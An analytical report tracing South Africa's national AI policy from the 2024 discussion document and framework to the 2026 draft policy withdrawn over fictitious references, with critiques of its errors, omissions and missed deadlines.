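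Fokane worried that the rules would come too late, since the department did not plan to publish its ethics and governance framework, or its regulations on standards, competition, data and intellectual property, until 2025. Pierce thought those dates were too early. Both had a point. The Electoral Commission and the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law, were already preparing for AI-generated disinformation in the May election without a national policy to guide them. But a department still circulating a rough draft in April 2024 was unlikely to finish four sets of regulations by the end of 2025.

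Most of the critics named in the press were lawyers at commercial firms. Trade unions hardly appear in the coverage, even though two of the document's four priorities were about jobs.

### How serious were the errors?

The charge of carelessness is justified. The document gives some GDP figures in thousands of trillions, but the entire world economy was worth a little over 100 trillion US dollars in 2023, and no country's GDP is close to a thousand trillion in dollars or rand. The document probably labels billions as trillions. This is easy to correct, but a reader who relied on the table would overstate GDP by a factor of a thousand.

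The Werksmans complaint about conflicting provisions is harder to judge. BusinessTech says a regulatory approach would be developed and implemented from 2025 to 2027, Fokane gives 2025 for several sets of regulations, and the main timetable lists AI regulation in 2026. These dates are compatible if the department meant to start with narrow rules and add a general law later, but the document should have explained that.

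Omitting the data policy was a more serious fault than either of these, because the DCDT had drafted that policy itself and developers need data to train AI systems. Pierce noticed that the discussion document hinted at data sovereignty, the idea that a country should control data about its own people, without mentioning the policy that dealt with it. A plan for language models and shared computers needed to settle which data South African developers could use and where they could store it.

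### From April to October 2024

The department does not appear to have published a revised plan or the comments it had promised to collect. The African National Congress lost its majority in the 29 May election, and President Ramaphosa formed a coalition government. Malatsi, the new communications minister, came from the Democratic Alliance, which had been the main opposition party.

The framework appeared about six weeks after Malatsi took office. On 14 August, TechCentral reported that the department had published it, was inviting comments by email, and hoped to finish formal consultations by the end of September. But Pretorius, Ongeso and colleagues (2024), lawyers at Bowmans, found that the department had not put the framework on its official website and that the consultation process was unclear.

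They also thought Malatsi might push AI harder, since his party's manifesto had promised to use it against cybercrime. There is little sign of this in the framework, whose security measures are mainly about protecting AI systems from attack, not using AI to catch criminals. Officials had probably written much of it before Malatsi took over, since he had arrived so recently.

The department formally published the framework in October, but sources disagree on the day. Michalsons gives 16 October, with comments due by 22 November. Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* gives 25 October, with comments due by 29 November. The department may have reissued the notice and allowed an extra week, which would explain both sets of dates. The later deadline is the better one to use because Engineering News reported it near the end of the comment period.

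The framework circulated in August 2024 and opened for formal comment in October, which is why sources date it differently. The 2026 draft policy refers to the framework "of August 2024", while the OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies, gives October.

### What the framework argues

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) has 13 numbered pages, compared with 53 in the discussion document. It starts by claiming that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and will affect every sector. Without a policy, the department argued, job losses, privacy problems and ethical dilemmas could overshadow the benefits. A national policy would give each sector a basis for its own strategy and regulators a basis for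 rules, "and potentially an AI Act".

To define the problem, the department used the Futures Triangle, a method associated with the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah. An analyst lists three kinds of influence on the future and then considers how they interact:

- The *push of the present* covers current trends. The department listed technological progress, economic need, demand for better services and the spread of AI rules abroad.
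- The *pull of the future* covers goals, here economic transformation, social equity, sustainable development and leadership in Africa.
- The *weight of the past* covers obstacles. The department named the digital divide, historical inequality, institutional inertia and outdated laws.

It then compared them in pairs. Pressure to adopt AI quickly may conflict with unequal access to the internet, for example, so the framework calls for investment in basic digital infrastructure. That is sensible, but the method did not help the department choose between options. The framework defines the push of the present as "quantitative factors" but gives no quantities, and it does not rank the obstacles or estimate the cost of removing them. If a government could fund either rural broadband or a supercomputer, the triangle would not help it decide between them.

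The rest of the framework has twelve pillars, each with an aim and a few measures. Four cover building and using AI: talent, digital infrastructure, research and innovation, and the public sector. The other eight cover ethical guidelines, privacy, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility, and cultural and human values. The measures are mostly broad. Under professional responsibility, for instance, the department proposed ethics training and a code of conduct for AI professionals.

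The framework is clearer than the discussion document but contains some slips. Its table of contents lists only nine of the twelve pillars. It also describes the National Development Plan as a vision of a future in which "poverty, unemployment and equality are overcome", where "inequality" was evidently meant.

### What the department kept

| Subject | Discussion document | 2024 framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
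| Targets | Numbers for skills, startups and investment | None |
| Timetable | Steps from 2024 to 2028 | None |
| Sectors | Five priority sectors | Examples such as health, education, agriculture and finance |
| AIISA | Central role, with 11 hubs | Not mentioned |
| Advisory council | To advise the minister | Not mentioned |
| Ethics | Six principles | Most of the twelve pillars |
| Data policy | No link to the draft data and cloud policy | General data rules, still no link |
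| Responsibility | No body assigned to each action | No body assigned to each action |

The framework indirectly explains why it leaves out the numbers. It divides policy-making into formulation, adoption, implementation, and monitoring and evaluation, and assigns budgets, responsibilities and timelines to the implementation stage. Leaving out the numbers was a reasonable response to targets that the department couldn't justify, but it didn't address Pierce's main complaint. He had asked for clear deliverables with a name beside each one, and the department removed most of the deliverables.

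The omission of AIISA is stranger. The framework proposes to "establish dedicated AI research centres" without mentioning that the DCDT had been opening them since 2022. Officials may have wanted to keep existing programmes out of a general policy, but a reader new to the subject could think South Africa was starting from nothing.

The framework also gives jobs less prominence. It mentions job losses as a risk and lower unemployment as a goal, but no pillar deals with employment and the social support fund is gone. The department did act on some of the concerns about education, proposing AI teaching from basic education to university. To address loss of control, it proposed human oversight of critical decisions, especially those involving generative AI.

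It is hard to show that the discussion document influenced any of this. The framework's reference list includes the PC4IR report but not the discussion document or anything from the summit. The department called the framework a "first step" and, according to TechCentral, credited "extensive international benchmarking". Michalsons wrote that the April plan had "sparked the dialogue", which plausibly describes the order of events but doesn't identify anything officials took from the plan.

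The shared ethical principles are weak evidence that the discussion document influenced the framework, because governments and international bodies commonly use similar lists. The same department published both texts within five months, so the same officials may well have worked on both, and they may have dropped the targets because critics attacked them. A published summary of the April comments, with the department's responses, could have settled the question.

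### The 2026 draft policy and its withdrawal

The link between the framework and the 2026 draft policy is much clearer. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies said in the draft that it had used the framework, 32 submissions about the framework, and consultations within government. The draft repeats most of the framework's Futures Triangle section nearly word for word, with "equality" corrected to "inequality". It also keeps all twelve of the framework's pillars as "building blocks" under six new pillars, and adds two more, on small businesses and international cooperation.

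The 86-page draft restored several things the framework had left out. It has a pillar on inclusive growth and jobs, proposes retraining for workers in affected industries, and refers to the National Policy on Data and Cloud. It calls for a review of AIISA's mandate and adequate funding for the institute, whose name it gives as the "Artificial Institute of South Africa". It also assigns roles to existing bodies, such as research funding to the science department and investment in industrial projects to the Industrial Development Corporation.

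The draft also proposed seven new institutions, including a regulator, an ethics board, an ombudsperson, a safety institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when liability was unclear. This addresses the complaint about responsibility better than either 2024 text, but it would create a large new bureaucracy for which the department had not yet secured funding.

The department also set unrealistic dates again. It planned to finalise the policy in 2025/26 but did not publish the draft until 10 April 2026, after that financial year had ended.

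On 26 April, Malatsi announced on X that he was withdrawing the draft (Fasken, *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, 2026). According to DLA Piper, at least 10% of its academic references were fictitious. Malatsi later said that he and his colleagues had not examined the bibliography (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026). Readers cannot check the evidence for a proposal if the reference is false, though the proposal may still be sound. The discussion document had also been carelessly sourced, which was an early sign of the problem.

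Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand chairs the review panel. In September Malatsi promised a new draft by March, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the drafters had until 30 November to finish and that the text was due before Cabinet by March 2027. The public will not see it until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.

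According to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), officials told MPs in late November that they had no mandate to brief them on the rewrite, while the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. In early December, it was still unclear whether the drafters had met their deadline.

The discussion document's concern about jobs also remains unresolved. *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that Rosman expects very large job losses and says the policy cannot yet fully address them. TechCentral's 4 December interview, *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026), also covers who should be held responsible when AI "goes rogue", which is close to the loss-of-control risk in the discussion document.

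### The deadlines and what happened

| Planned step | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Expert Advisory Council | 2024 | No members announced |
| Ethics framework and specific regulations | 2025 | Ethical principles in drafts, no AI regulations |
| 11 AIISA hubs | 2025 | Four launched or scheduled by May 2024, no sign of eleven |
| AI regulation | 2026 | No adopted policy or AI Act |

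Rosman's panel does not count as the promised council, because Malatsi appointed it only after the first draft policy had failed.

The evidence on hubs is less complete because the 2026 draft mentions hubs at various institutions without giving a number. More may have opened since May 2024, but if the department were close to its goal of eleven, it would have had good reason to include the figure in a national policy.

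The false references explain only part of the delay in regulation. Cabinet approved the withdrawn draft in the spring of 2026 and should receive the new one by March 2027, so the withdrawal delayed the policy by about a year. Even without the withdrawal, the department would have been collecting comments until 10 June 2026, leaving less than seven months to revise the policy, return to Cabinet and put rules in place. If Cabinet approves the redraft in March 2027 and the public again has sixty days to comment, the department cannot finish the policy before about the middle of that year.
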